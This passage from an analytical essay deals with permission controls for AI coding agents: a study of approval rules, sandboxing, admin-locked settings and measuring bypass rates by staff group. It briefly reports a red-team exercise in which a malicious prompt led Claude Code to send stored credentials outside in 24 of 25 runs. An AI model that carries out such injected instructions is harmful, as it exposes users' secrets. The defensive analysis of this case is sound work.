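| | Approved every action | Wrote rules first |
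|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions | 238 | 245 |
| Blocked by a "never" rule | – | 31 |
| Run under an "allow" rule | – | 15 |
| Sent to a prompt | 238 | 199 |
| Approved at the prompt | 96 (40%) | 133 (67%) |

The whole difference between the groups comes from how they answered the prompts, not from the rules. If the people who wrote the rules had approved 40% of their prompts, as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group's 60%.

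The strictest people had perhaps already chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts, but this could explain only part of the gap. If the rule writers had been asked about every action and had approved at the first group's rate, they would have approved about 99 of their 245 overreaching actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that reached a prompt, the approval rate for those 199 would have been 50%, not 67%.

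So writing rules may have made people more willing to approve, perhaps because they felt they had already set limits. Yan did not plan this part of the analysis in advance and says the data can't identify the cause. Yan also added 19 of the 35 rule writers later, without random assignment, to make the group sizes more equal. But the gap in blocked overreach was slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25 points.

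Participants preferred "ask" even for reading private information, though every attempt to do so in the simulated day was overreach and "never" would have stopped no useful work. Only ten people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received. They couldn't know beforehand that every attempt would be overreach, and elsewhere "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the participants' own tasks required. Someone whose rule blocks a few necessary actions in real life has a reason to change it to "ask" or "allow".

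The rules did not reliably save time either. Participants who wrote rules spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to write them, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action. This difference could be due to chance. The saving should grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would cover before they choose, and estimating how many prompts choosing "ask" would produce. Another suggestion is for the system to detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. That would help only if the approvals reflect what the user wants. A tired user's approvals would lead to a bad proposal, which the same tired user would have to judge.

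Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, which go ahead when it ends unless the user cancels them. This would treat inattention as approval, so it is reasonable only for actions that people really can undo.

### Sandboxes that fit the work

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code's sandbox has to limit both files and the network. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send private files out, and without the file limit it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

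According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't say how it measured this or whether the people who turned on the sandbox had work that especially suited it.

In the earlier cost example, an 84% cut would leave 16 of the developer's 100 daily prompts and reduce the cost of checking from $16.67 to $2.67. A developer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents $3.40 a day in losses, so checking would now save more than it costs. This is the strongest argument for prediction 5 that the figures allow, but it assumes that every dangerous command still causes a prompt, and a command that deletes the project's own files can run inside the sandbox without one.

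The sandbox had been available for about eight months when Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Offering a less annoying option wasn't enough to end bypassing. The sandbox was optional, though, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bypass-mode users had ever tried it. Anthropic also describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because users have to configure it for each new capability.

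The makers advise users to adjust the sandbox instead of repeatedly approving the same exceptions. OpenAI tells Codex users whose ordinary work keeps needing review to "fix the boundary first", for example by adding one neighbouring folder that the agent often needs.

A control can also fit a whole group of users badly. Anthropic argues that asking for approval is workable in Claude Code because most users are developers who can read a shell command. Most users of Cowork, its assistant for general office work, can't. Anthropic therefore runs Cowork's code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and lets users make a folder read-only or protect its files from deletion. The first version had no way to grant exceptions from inside or outside the machine, so users couldn't approve one by reflex. Removing the decision is a bigger change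 than putting a safety lever on both sides of a pistol, which only makes the lever easier to reach.

The stricter design caused new problems. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, so Anthropic moved the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent executes inside it. Corporate security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't see into the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but this doesn't provide live monitoring. Security teams often decide whether a company may use a product, so a control that suits employees may still fail if it doesn't suit the security team.

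Limits on an AI system's file and network access can stop harm even when an attacker has fooled its user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent stored credentials to an outside address 24 times. Anthropic concludes that only such limits would have stopped the attack, since the employee had given the instruction and a human contractor would have followed it too.

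### Settings that only an administrator can change

Locked settings are the main challenge to prediction 5, because they can stop people from turning a control off without making it more convenient. If an organisation bans bypass mode and the ban works, nobody there uses it, whereas making the control more convenient would probably still leave some people using bypass mode.

The lock requires no extra work from the developer, but the administrator who maintains the policy must now handle every legitimate exception. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for changes every hour when an organisation delivers its settings from Anthropic's servers, so an administrator can correct a bad rule the same day. That helps only if developers report the problem and the administrator acts on it.

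An administrator also has to check where the policy applies, because the same settings don't automatically apply to every kind of session, such as those on company laptops and those in the cloud. Anthropic recommends confirming that the policy is in force on one machine before sending it to the rest.

The greater risk is that people take the blocked work to an unapproved AI agent that the employer does not control or log. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

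A lock can therefore make the figures look better while increasing the risk. An administrator can check for this by comparing each team's use of the approved agent before and after the lock is introduced. If a team's use halves but its output stays the same, some of its work has probably moved to another tool.

Anthropic lets organisations on its enterprise plan give each group its own settings, so the lock can differ between groups. For example, data engineers could have access to the storage services they need while the accounts department has no access, and bypass mode could be off for both. To use these settings well, the organisation has to know which group has the problem.

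### Counting bypasses by group

An organisation that runs AI agents can find out how well a control holds in use by counting how many people in each group bypass it. It first has to decide what counts as a bypass. Starting a session in bypass mode on an ordinary work computer should count, but doing so in a throwaway container shouldn't. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out people who keep the approval prompts on and approve everything.

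Much of the data may already exist. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how an organisation can collect records of Claude Code's activity for all its staff. For Cowork, Anthropic lists a record for every permission decision, which can include the permission mode and the user's email address. The organisation has to add each person's job to these records, and should tell staff what it is collecting and why.

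In an invented example, 24 of the 200 staff who use an agent at a company bypassed its permission prompts last month. The breakdown by job suggests a cause other than ordinary indiscipline, but a manager who saw only the overall rate of 12% might blame indiscipline and send everyone a reminder.

| Group | Staff | Bypassed the control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineers | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 180 | 10 | 5.6% |
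| All staff | 200 | 24 | 12% |

If the job made no difference, we would expect two or three of the 20 data engineers to have bypassed the prompts. The chance of 14 or more doing so would then be less than one in a billion, assuming people decided independently. The control probably obstructs something that the data engineers do every day and their colleagues rarely do, which would make it a misfit. This is more likely than the data engineers being more than twelve times as careless as their colleagues.

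However, people don't always decide independently to bypass a control. One respected engineer may have shared a settings file with the whole team, much as shooters copied Jeff Cooper. The company can check by comparing how often the control interrupts each group. If data engineers get 60 prompts a day and everyone else gets eight, the control is probably the cause. If both groups get about the same number, the company should ask where the engineers' settings came from.

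The next step is to sit with a few data engineers while they work and ask what they were doing when they turned the prompts off. If they were moving tables between two storage services that the control treats as outside the company, the administrator can add both services to that group's trusted list. The company should promise not to punish anyone for answering, because people who expect punishment will hide their workarounds and make the next count unreliable. For a new control, the company can ask these questions before anyone has bypassed it, as designers do when they rate a machine guard under ISO 14119.

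The company should then give the new settings to ten of the 20 data engineers, chosen at random, remove the old bypass settings from all 20 so that they choose again, and repeat the count after a month. Without the reset, a bypass saved in spring could still be there in autumn and make a good fix seem to have failed. If seven of the ten engineers with the old control bypass it again and only one of the ten with the new control does, the fix has probably worked, and the other ten should get it too. If both groups bypass their control equally often, the company has misunderstood the problem and should go back to watching people work.

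If the data engineers' bypass rate fell to that of their colleagues, the total number of people bypassing the control would drop from 24 to about 11. If a reminder halved bypassing among the other 180 staff, the total would drop only to 19. It is still worth talking to the ten people in that group who bypass the control, because they may have ten different reasons.

The administrator should ban bypass mode for the data engineers only once the new settings let them do their work. An earlier ban would end the count without solving the problem, and the engineers would still have tables to move.
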